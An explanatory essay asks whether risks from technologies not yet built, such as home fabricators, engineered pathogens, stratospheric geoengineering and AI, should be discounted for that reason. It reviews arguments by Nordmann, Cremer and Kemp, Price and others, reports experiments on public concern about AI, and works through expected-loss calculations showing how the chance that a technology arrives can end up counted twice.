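# Should Risks That Depend on Undeveloped Technology Be Discounted for That Reason?

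## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

People who work to prevent large-scale harm have to choose which dangers to address first. Some dangers, such as an influenza pandemic or a nuclear war, could arise from nature or from technology already in use. These are risks from existing means. Other dangers depend on technology that nobody has yet produced in working form, and these are risks from undeveloped technology. A common argument is that risks from existing means deserve priority because risks from undeveloped technology are speculative. Opponents reply that a danger should count according to how likely and how severe it is, whether or not the technology behind it exists yet.

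The disagreement has come up over nanotechnology, synthetic biology, geoengineering and artificial intelligence, and it bears on how funders allocate money. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up grants from the American funder Open Philanthropy and found $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million for potential risks from AI, though not all of the AI money went to the most extreme scenarios.

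### The case for putting existing dangers first

The case for discounting these risks begins with scarcity. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that a government passes only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Attention is scarce too, since people take cues from one another about what to worry about. In *If and Then*, a critique of debates about nanotechnology, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) called ethical concern a scarce resource.

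The argument ranks risks by how much is known about them, since scarcity alone does not determine the order. Richards and colleagues, who are AI researchers, want to start with the large-scale suffering that current or imminent technologies are already known to be able to cause. Researchers have documented such harms and proposed remedies. A technology that nobody has built has no accident record, and no one can test a defence against it. Cremer and Kemp argue that storytelling takes the place of this evidence. A danger with few empirical constraints can be ranked above a well-studied one, such as climate change, because its advocates can tell a seemingly complete story of how everyone dies and critics cannot yet rule it out. The ranking then reflects the preferences and imagination of whoever drew it up. Waiting also seems to carry little risk on this view, because Richards and colleagues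 expect a dangerous technology to pass visible checkpoints during its development, when people could still raise its priority.

The argument is that time or money spent on an existing danger addresses a harm that certainly can happen, often with some record of what helps, while spending it on an unbuilt technology may address a harm that never could have happened.

Two risks from the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) illustrate this argument. The first is pandemic disease, such as Spanish flu and smallpox, which together killed hundreds of millions of people. The second is atomically precise manufacturing, in which small fabricators, perhaps in people's homes, would assemble products atom by atom. If such machines worked, their owners could make a very wide range of goods cheaply and out of sight of governments, and arms control would become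 far harder. Health ministries can use past death tolls to plan for pandemics, and a vaccine factory built this year would be useful in the next influenza pandemic, but no one has a fabricator to examine. On this argument, a minister with money for one programme would build the vaccine factory, and most people would probably agree.

The brief concedes much of this. It accepts that historical frequencies cannot gauge the probability of such risks and that any judgement about them will involve some speculation. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) adds that the risks from new technologies have historically been small compared with the benefits, though unprecedented dangers may be the exception. Both sides therefore accept that there is speculation, and they disagree mostly about what follows from it.

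The vaccine factory may take priority simply because influenza is more likely to cause harm, a reason that has little to do with whether the fabricator exists. Richards and colleagues are content to spend little on the risk of an asteroid strike because it is improbable, even though one has happened before and needs no technology. So they rank risks at least partly by probability. Hardly anyone objects to ranking influenza above fabricators for as long as influenza is the likelier source of comparable harm. The stronger, contested claim is that the technology's absence should lower the priority of a risk again, even after someone has estimated the probability of harm with every doubt about the technology already counted. That extra reduction is the further discount.

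The disagreement is sharpest over existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. How these risks rank depends heavily on how one treats estimates about new technology. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess of between 0 and 0.05% per century for extinction from natural hazards. They also report the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century. Human-made dangers account for most of the gap. AI is the largest risk on Ord's list, and he called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative".

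### Three doubts inside the word "speculative"

Someone who calls a risk speculative may mean that engineers might never build the technology, that nobody can predict when it would arrive, or that it might not do much harm if it were built. Different evidence is relevant to each of these doubts.

Whether something can be built is a question for science and engineering. Nordmann distinguishes physical possibility, which covers whatever the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, which covers what humans can actually make. Even if a physicist shows that a home fabricator would break no law of nature, humans may still be unable to make one.

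When a technology will arrive is a question for forecasters. Nordmann cites talk of molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, which from 2007 means between 2027 and 2057. A range that wide matters because defences have a lead time, the time needed to prepare them before the danger arrives. A late date can be a good reason to postpone work on a danger, but it is not a reason to think the danger unreal.

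Whether a working fabricator would cause harm is a separate question, because it might turn out slow, expensive or easy to police. Richards and colleagues raise this kind of doubt separately from any doubt about whether the technology can be built. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that developers produce an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task. They still think extinction very unlikely, since such a system would depend on people for its power, chips and raw materials and would have reason to keep them alive.

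The last doubt also applies to products already on sale. Anyone who worried about mobile phones on the evidence available in 2013, for example, was speculating about a mechanism. Hansen and Tickner reviewed that evidence in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and could not say whether phones were safe or dangerous. Most expert reviews had concluded that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use. A few small studies of longer use had reported slightly more of certain brain tumours, and laboratory studies had found effects on cells, but their meaning for health was unknown.

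People can know even less than this about products already in use. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from case studies of past hazards, distinguishes between risk, where people can attach probabilities to known outcomes; uncertainty, where they have no adequate basis for the probabilities; and ignorance, where some outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Doctors prescribed the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilboestrol in ignorance, and its effects on their patients' children came as a complete surprise.

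A risk from undeveloped technology, on the other hand, can rest on science that few people dispute. The Future of Humanity Institute's researchers warned of an engineered pathogen that would combine high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period. Natural diseases show each property separately, so epidemiologists need no new theory to see that the combination would be disastrous. The doubt is whether someone could make it. Cremer and Kemp give a similar case from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. If governments sprayed particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and hide much of the warming, and a war or an eruption then disabled the spraying system for a long time, the hidden warming would arrive quickly. No such system is running, but the prediction follows from ordinary climate physics, even if other effects of the spraying are poorly understood.

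Whether a technology exists is thus a weak guide to how well anyone understands the danger. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold, or a plausibility assessment, to keep the field from focusing on highly improbable or fictional events. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a plausible pathway as one consistent with background knowledge. The engineered pathogen and the failure of the spraying system would both pass that test. Such a threshold would exclude implausible scenarios without penalising every technology that does not exist yet.

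### What "priority" can mean

Richards and colleagues object to treating extinction from AI as a global priority on a level with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they do not want research on it to stop. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, because "priority" can refer to several commitments that require very different amounts of resources.

Thinking is the cheapest response, since it takes only a few people to work out whether an alleged danger is coherent. Research costs more and may need laboratories. Monitoring means watching for signs that the technology is getting closer. Preparation means building defences or institutions before the danger arrives. Restriction means limiting or banning the work itself, which denies its benefits to everyone who would have gained from it.

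Although the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers were alarmed, they mostly recommended modest commitments. They judged many of the risks too unknown or too distant for confident policies against any specific outcome. They proposed paying scientists and engineers to report on the dangers of their own fields, adding unprecedented technologies to official risk registers, and giving researchers an anonymous way to report safety concerns. To prepare, they suggested early detection of new pathogens and general-purpose vaccines and antivirals, among other measures. These would be just as useful in a natural pandemic, so spending on them partly avoids the choice between existing and future dangers.

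The standard of evidence can also vary with the commitment. The European Environment Agency lists several levels of proof that laws and institutions have used, from "scientific suspicion of risk" up to "beyond all reasonable doubt". Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators needed only a scientific suspicion to act against a substance, while manufacturers had to show safety beyond all reasonable doubt. Hansen and Tickner do not count a decision to study a hazard further as regulation. A suspicion about fabricators might be enough to justify a small research grant but far from enough to justify a ban.

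Speculative risks should not automatically be limited to the least demanding commitments, though. Cremer and Kemp are sceptical of speculation, but they also complain that the field too seldom considers bans and moratoriums and prefers to fund research into safer versions of dangerous technology. Tractability, or how much a given amount of effort now would reduce the risk, matters as well as cost. Monitoring might be highly tractable for a machine whose design nobody knows, while work on a specific defence against it achieves almost nothing.

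### How to judge a past warning

Both camps appeal to history, mainly to warnings about nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer, climate change and nanotechnology. Here, an early warning means a public or documented claim, made before the harm, that identifies a hazard and gives a reason to expect it. Three tests apply, and a warning can pass one and fail another: whether the hazard proved real, whether the concern was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and whether the response was proportionate and useful.

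Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if regulators acted on it and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. This requires positive evidence of safety. A lack of evidence of harm is not enough, as the European Environment Agency shows with the cattle disease BSE, which vets first identified in 1986. British officials kept citing the absence of evidence of harm while nobody was looking for it. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Positive evidence is also needed to call a warning missed, meaning that the hazard was real and nobody acted in time. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without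 any demonstrated harm.

It is harder to judge whether a decision was reasonable after learning its outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 students the story of a city deciding whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter. The watchman would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring him was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Only 24% of the students who decided in advance would have hired the watchman, but 57% of those who saw the same evidence and also learned that a flood had followed held that the city should have hired one. Instructing some of the second group to imagine other outcomes made no measurable difference.

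Good luck also distorts judgement. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people rate an identical decision more highly when it turns out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of their experiments with 692 participants, who judged a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. Participants who read that the operation had failed rated the decision markedly lower, even among those who said that outcomes should not count. The same bias probably makes warnings seem foolish or obvious depending on whether the harm occurs.

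Whether a response to a warning is useful has to be judged separately from whether the warning is sound. An expensive measure can fail to reduce a hazard even when the warning was sound, and monitoring funded because of a mistaken warning can later help with a different hazard. The European Environment Agency asked contributors to its case studies for the costs and benefits of action and inaction, and they found this the hardest question to answer.

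The drawbridge example also shows why a harmless outcome does not refute a warning of a small chance. Two popular estimates among the students were 5% and 15% a year. At 15% the watchman is worth the money, yet 85 winters out of 100 would pass without a flood and the watchman would seem a waste. One dry winter barely helps to decide between the estimates, since its probability is 95% on the lower estimate and 85% on the higher. Ten dry winters in a row have a probability of about 60% on the lower estimate and 20% on the higher, which favours the lower by three to one but does not settle the question. A new technology seldom offers ten comparable trials. If the city does hire the watchman, the watchman may also be the reason a winter passes without a flood.

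Some warnings, such as the one about home fabricators, cannot be scored yet because the technology they concern has not arrived. The mobile phone is a different case, because the product exists and more years of data could settle the matter. Counting the fabricator warning as a false alarm or as a danger foreseen would credit the sceptics or their opponents with a success they have not had, so the honest course is to leave it out. But leaving out warnings about slow or stalled technologies makes the remaining cases lean towards technologies that arrived soon after somebody began to worry about them.

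## Arguments for discounting, and the replies to them

Nobody can check a warning about an unbuilt machine against events, so the dispute is largely about reasoning, especially how people get from a machine that might exist to a duty to act now. Nordmann's *If and Then* is the clearest published attack on that step. Its main subject is human enhancement, meaning technology that would remove the limits of human bodies and minds, for instance by ending ageing or adding new senses. It therefore deals more with promises than with dangers, and some of its objections apply to catastrophes better than others do.

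### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Nordmann begins with sentences that propose a possible technical development and then draw a consequence that seems to demand immediate attention. For example, if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's thoughts, so lawyers should start protecting mental privacy. By the end of the sentence, the doubt about whether the development will happen has disappeared, although nobody has resolved it. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

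Nordmann's sharpest example is life extension. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is accused of complicity in murder, even though the doubt is about biology.

Growth curves make it easier to overlook doubts about whether a technology is possible. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which paralysed patients were using to spell out words. According to the minutes, the rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and at a similar pace of improvement it might approach natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, because scientists had not established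 that a thought is an object in one person's brain that a machine could read.

Loose analogies have the same effect. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature, which makes a memory implant seem like one more in a long series of such attempts. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world more manageable for people with limited bodies without changing those limits.

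In both cases the speaker infers what engineers can make from what the laws of nature allow. Nordmann borrows a comparison from the logician Alasdair Urquhart. A mathematician can define an abstract computer that passes for a human in conversation, but the definition does not show that anyone could build one, because a real machine has limited time and memory.

According to *Against nanoethics*, a blog account of a meeting at which Nordmann spoke, the remedies he wanted included an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, and a study by historians and statisticians of the claim that technology in general grows exponentially. Experts would still spend time on remote technology, but they would examine the "if" before anyone worked on the "then". For home fabricators, this means asking chemists whether the machine can work before asking diplomats to draft a treaty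 about it.

That is good advice about the order of work, and it should lead to better probabilities, but it does not support the further discount. If the chemists put the chance of a working fabricator at 2%, anyone who uses that 2% throughout the rest of the argument has avoided foreshortening, and Nordmann's objection is not a reason to reduce the figure again.

Later defenders of anticipation accept much of his diagnosis but think it covers only one way of using scenarios. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, distinguishes four ways. A predictive user treats the scenario as a forecast and prepares for it. A strategic user picks a future to reach or avoid and plans accordingly. An exploratory user compares several plausible futures, partly to show that none is fixed. A critical-hermeneutic user examines the scenario as a product of the present, and asks who is promoting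 it and what they have assumed.

Foreshortening is mainly a danger for people who use scenarios to predict. They are less likely to mistake a scenario for destiny when they consider it alongside two incompatible ones. Urueña also points out that Nordmann himself recommends "vision assessment", the close examination of promises about the future, which belongs to the critical approach. But Urueña concedes that strategic planners can hardly avoid treating some future as settled, because they need a target. Anyone who builds a defence against a risk also has to decide what to defend against, so the reply supports thinking and research about remote dangers better than it supports expensive preparation for them.

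Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who first answered the critics in 2010, makes a similar distinction. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technology as long as people clarify what sort of knowledge it rests on. He calls such reflection explorative philosophy, not applied ethics. A philosopher who imagines mind-reading machines might learn something about why privacy matters, but that would not yet justify a regulator in making a rule. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws on the history of environmental ethics, adds that speculation can bring out neglected values and raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Speculation can have these benefits even if the imagined technology is never built.

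### Whether remote futures are intelligible

Nordmann also argues that some questions about enhanced humans make no sense, because judging a transformed future requires a standpoint and he finds each available one untenable. He considers the idea of a fixed human nature historically implausible. Today's standards seem irrelevant, because the question assumes that people will have left them behind. It would be paternalistic to decide for future people what is good for them, but refusing to judge at all would mean giving up on ethics.

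Nordmann adds that people cannot imagine being something other than what they are. They can imagine a single trait improving, such as memory or lifespan. But nobody can say whether humanity as a whole would be better if more people resembled Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of such people would start fighting each other.

This objection has little force against a warning of mass death. Fearing an engineered pathogen does not require imagining a new kind of being, and everyone understands what it would mean for the people they know to die. Nordmann himself repeats the philosopher Günther Anders's observation that, since atomic weapons, humans could cause their own extinction at any time, and he does not treat that prospect as unintelligible.

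The objection does apply to some definitions of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp examine the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early work, in which failure to reach "technological maturity" counts as an existential catastrophe. That definition puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Accepting this requires the kind of judgement about transformed beings that Nordmann distrusts. Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and his objection would then not apply to a warning of extinction.

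### Who has to produce the evidence

People who compete for public attention normally have to make their case, just as anyone who wants action on global warming has to show that the threat is real. Nordmann accuses Bostrom and Toby Ord of reversing this burden in their 2006 paper on cognitive enhancement. They suspected that many opponents of enhancement favour whatever exists, and they proposed a test. Anyone who objects to both raising and lowering human intelligence should explain why the present level happens to be best. Nordmann replies that people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future now have to prove that they are free of bias. He compares this to the way creationists demand absolute proof from evolutionary biologists and claim equal standing when they do not get it.

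Nordmann finds the same move in a 2006 essay by Bostrom on AI. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, seemed at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption, and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann takes this to mean that anything not known to be impossible should be taken seriously. That reading is somewhat harsh, since Bostrom's conclusion was modest. But Nordmann is right that we can't derive a probability from ignorance, and saying only that something might happen doesn't show how much anyone should spend on it.

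The best reply is that the worse a potential disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, as Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar*. Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistake would do more damage.

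Price's main historical case is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at closer to 1 in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species. To dismiss a warning of extinction, a critic would need to be at least that confident that it was wrong.

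How well this answers Nordmann depends on the case. Being unprepared for cleverer people would be far less serious than extinction, so the harm from being wrong does little to support Bostrom and Ord's test. It does much more to support a warning about an engineered pandemic. However, the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system they were worried about, and Price admits that nobody is in that position with an AI system that does not exist yet.

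Price also has to deal with the person who invents an enormous disaster and demands action however tiny its probability, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. His practical answer is to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This brings back the check on the quality of the "if" that Nordmann wanted, although Nordmann wants it done before ethicists and planners start work, and Price before critics dismiss the danger. They disagree about what to do until the check is done, and the size of the possible loss seems a better guide to that than the absence of the technology.

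### The contrast with global warming

Nordmann uses global warming as an example of a legitimate concern about the future. He writes that the public and politicians took care to convince themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible. The projection did not assume any entirely new capabilities or dramatic breakthroughs in basic science. Once people accepted the danger, they looked for political and technical ways to slow the warming, although Nordmann doubted that they were doing enough.

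A footnote illustrates the difference with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current trends continue. People who hear this ask whether the trends will continue and whether anything can stop them, and they look to the past and present for answers. They don't devise an ethics for life under water. With enhancement, he thinks, people turn to the ethics without first examining present conditions.

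Warming was supported by good evidence and needed no new technology. Nordmann does not separate these two features, though his reasons for trusting the climate projection nearly all concern evidence. The sudden failure of a stratospheric spraying system is a useful test of which feature matters, because no such system exists but the danger rests on ordinary climate physics. If evidence is what matters, this risk deserves consideration too.

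His own test for a reasonable extrapolation supports the same conclusion. He suggests looking at the research that people are funding now and examining the visions behind it, without deciding whether those visions will come true. By that standard, a laboratory with a grant to make pathogens more transmissible would be a present concern, whatever it eventually produces. Many risks from undeveloped technology would meet the standard, and most of the exceptions involve technology that nobody is trying to develop.

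Nordmann describes the error of treating an imagined future as though it were already real. Urueña adds that this is the usual error, but that with climate change it may be more harmful to keep treating the future as an abstraction.

### Present problems that ethicists passed over

The argument from scarcity needs examples of present problems that lost attention to remote ones. Nordmann and Rip (2009) tried to identify some in *Mind the gap revisited*. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later, Nordmann and Rip counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They thought most of this work was too futuristic and that a new gap had opened, with ethicists now too far ahead of the science.

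One of their examples is the brain implant. Ethicists were discussing how to protect privacy once machines could routinely read thoughts, while doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease with deep-brain stimulation, which sends current through implanted electrodes. The treatment can help patients greatly, but it can also alter their moods and even their personalities. Nordmann and Rip say nanoethicists mostly overlooked this.

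Their other example is medical diagnosis. Ethicists worried about tests that would reveal diseases nobody could treat. Nordmann and Rip thought the ethicists should first have asked whether the extra data would reveal anything, since data are of little use until someone has established what causes the disease. Remote monitoring of patients got relatively little attention, although it was likely to change relations between patients, doctors and hospitals.

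Critics attribute the early ethical debate about nanotechnology to incentives. The technology's most enthusiastic promoters were the first to call for that debate, because serious debate about a product makes it seem more credible. Ethicists were glad to take part, since philosophers have always liked hypothetical cases. By contrast, *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis points out that the medicine and biotechnology bioethicists studied had existed long before their field took shape in the 1960s.

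In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors had already defended speculation on the grounds that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than facing a disruptive technology unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this leaves out the opportunity cost, the value of whatever else ethicists could have done with the time.

In a reply to Nordmann that Grunwald later built on, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called speculation a red herring. She agreed that people should use limited resources well, but thought they should choose the work that does the most good, whether or not it concerns something current or likely. If an outcome is bad enough, preparing for it can be worthwhile even when it is improbable. She also warned that banning excessively speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

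Roache seems right in principle. An opportunity cost is a loss of value, so anyone who appeals to it has already agreed to compare values. Nordmann and Rip's complaint still matters in practice. If promoters and publishers reward ethicists for writing about exciting futures, ethicists will probably overrate the importance of those futures, and a habit of looking at present technology first might correct the error. But the correction belongs in the estimate of how likely and how important the remote problem is. Someone who corrects that estimate and also applies the habit corrects for the same bias twice.

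### The case for ordinary vulnerabilities

Some researchers who take extinction seriously think their field pays too much attention to spectacular dangers. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) observe that researchers tend to picture an existential risk as a single event with a direct path to killing everyone, such as a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI. Liu and colleagues consider this focus unhelpful because disaster can happen in other ways. They want researchers to study hazards together with vulnerabilities (the weaknesses that let a hazard do harm) and exposures (the conditions that put people in its way).

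If a volcanic eruption dimmed the sun for several years, the eruption would be the hazard. A world with little stored food would be vulnerable to it, and a country that imports most of its grain would be especially exposed. Nobody can stop the eruption, but governments can store food. According to *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster office similarly looks for hazards that could set off global cascades when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

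This is a good argument for resilience, which helps against both existing and future dangers. Stored food would help after an eruption, a nuclear war, or the failure of some technology that nobody has thought of yet. A planner can recommend resilience without knowing whether fabricators are possible. But resilience does not make the fabricator any less dangerous, and it will not help equally against everything, since stored food, for example, would do little to stop an engineered pathogen.

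Cremer and Kemp's objections concern method. Ord separates direct existential risks from "risk factors", which make a catastrophe more likely without causing one, and gives priority to the direct risks. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies or the Earth system well enough to make this distinction, given that economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead. They also complain that the standard definitions don't specify how severe or how probable a loss must be to count. Ord's estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that the survey can show whether AI is an existential risk.

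If the critics are right, a ranking that puts exotic technology at the top and ordinary disasters far below deserves less confidence. But given the same ignorance, no one can be sure that exotic technology belongs at the bottom. Their criticism supports wider margins of error for every risk on the list.

### Whether concern is a fixed stock

An ethicist who spends an afternoon on mind-reading machines cannot spend the same afternoon on deep-brain stimulation, but the number of ethicists can change over several years. Nordmann and Rip's own figures show a field going from a shortage of serious publications to more than 100 papers and reports in six years. Some of the people who wrote them might otherwise have written about deep-brain stimulation, but others might have worked on something unrelated to medicine or technology. The amount of public worry is even less fixed, because people can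 fear two things at once, and one fear may even increase the other.

To show that one worry displaces another, a researcher has to show that the second would have received more attention if the first had not grown. Open Philanthropy gave more for AI risks than for biosecurity, but this difference does not show where the AI money would otherwise have gone. It would be better evidence if a funder opened a programme on remote dangers and then cut its grants for present ones, while similar funders without such a programme kept theirs steady. For nanoethics, a researcher could compare the number of papers on deep-brain stimulation before and after the boom with the trend in a neighbouring field. Nordmann and Rip give examples of neglect but make no comparison of this kind.

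Researchers can test public opinion more directly by choosing at random which warning each person hears. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and other critics also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

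One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

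| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

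If people had a fixed amount of concern, these changes should be negative. Only one is, and it amounts to less than 5% of the scale. It came close to the usual threshold for significance but did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The clearest result in the table is positive, as participants in the first experiment who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. That fits the title of a forum post about the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, although the effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi looked for it again. In the third experiment, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

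These experiments count against displacement in public opinion, at least in the short run. They are less informative about the scarcity that worried Nordmann, because a participant can give every danger a ten, while an editor has only one front page and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. Hoes concluded cautiously, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

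Where time and money are limited, Price recommends that the same people work on near and distant risks of AI together. One of his reasons is that today's decisions about a technology can restrict later choices, so regulating a present harm may also affect a future one. This will sometimes be true, but trade-offs remain. An institution with one vacancy, for example, still has to choose between a specialist in biased hiring software and a specialist in loss of control.

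Campaigners face a similar choice over what to put in an advertisement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. A campaigner who focuses on extinction may therefore lose support that a message about present harms would have won. But a theme that moves so few people is also unlikely to divert much public concern from other issues.

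## Probability, expected loss and any further discount

Roache's advice to choose the work that does the most good requires some way to compare a danger that exists with one that does not exist yet. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For a risk from undeveloped technology, the probability has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the technology arrives in the period × chance of catastrophe in that period if it does

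The formula needs no term for a future without the technology, because this risk could not cause harm in that future. Other harms could still occur, but they would be counted as separate risks.

### Counting the missing technology once

This formula accounts for each of the doubts behind the word "speculative". Suppose, for illustration, that chemists think there is a 50% chance that home fabricators are technically possible, and forecasters think that, if they are possible, there is a 60% chance that someone will build one within 50 years. The chance that one is built in that time is then 30%. If a working fabricator would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3%.

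Anyone who warns of a 10% risk from fabricators has left out the chance of arrival, a mistake Nordmann called foreshortening the conditional. The opposite mistake is to accept the 3% and then lower the priority of the risk because nobody has built a fabricator, which counts the chance of arrival twice. If the second reduction is as large as the first, 3% becomes 0.9%, which would be correct only if the chance of arrival were 9%.

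### A worked comparison

Suppose risk A comes from existing means and has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95.1%, so the risk over that period is about 4.9%. Suppose risk B is the fabricator, at 3%, and assume the two catastrophes would be equally bad. A planner who ranked dangers by probability alone would start with A.

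But the planner's choice depends on how much of each risk the available effort would remove. Suppose that one unit of effort, such as a year's work by a team of specialists, would cut A by 1% of its current level and B by 5%. Working on A would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.049 percentage points, and working on B would lower it by 0.15, about three times as much.

Elga and colleagues (2025, *Cognition*) studied how people divide a budget among several risks when they want the best chance of surviving all of them. The best division depends on how likely each disaster is and how far spending reduces it, and the average division that people chose differed from the best one. Judging the example by the chance of escaping both catastrophes hardly changes the result. A unit of effort raises that chance by 0.047 points if spent on A and by 0.143 points if spent on B.

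With the other numbers fixed, B ranks above A unless the chance of arrival is below about 10%, so the planner does not need to know whether it is 25% or 40%. But counting that chance twice reverses the ranking, because it reduces the gain from working on B to 0.045 points, just below the gain from A.

Protection against either A or B will most likely turn out to have been unnecessary. There is a 70% chance that the machine won't arrive within the 50 years, and A probably won't cause a catastrophe even without the extra effort. Work on B may seem wasteful for this reason, but the same reason applies to work on A.

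Some critics would reject the calculation altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that evidence of existential risks is necessarily somewhat speculative and that governments have to set priorities, but it argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to help. A break-even point makes the forecasters' task easier, because they only have to say whether the chance that the technology arrives is above or below 10%. If their estimates range from 1% to 50%, they cannot settle even that, and the record of technology forecasts gives some reason to worry about this. But the unreliability comes from weak evidence, so the correction for it should depend on the evidence.

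### Weak evidence and the pull towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed such a correction in a 2011 post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He was replying partly to people who said that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support, since "any imaginable probability of success" would justify the expense. He argued that a rough estimate can mislead even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

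He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66. With the same adjustment, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

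The general method starts from a prior, which is what someone believed before seeing the estimate, such as the average for similar cases. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best adjusted figure is an average of the two. Each gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance, so the less certain figure counts for less:

adjusted figure = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

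With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 8 if its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, to 5 if that standard deviation is 1, and to about 0.1 if it is 10.

Adjusting an estimate toward a prior can justify a very large reduction, but the right size depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart they are. Karnofsky objects to multiplying estimates by 1%, 10% or 20% to be cautious. A uniform penalty for every technology that nobody has built would not account for those three factors.

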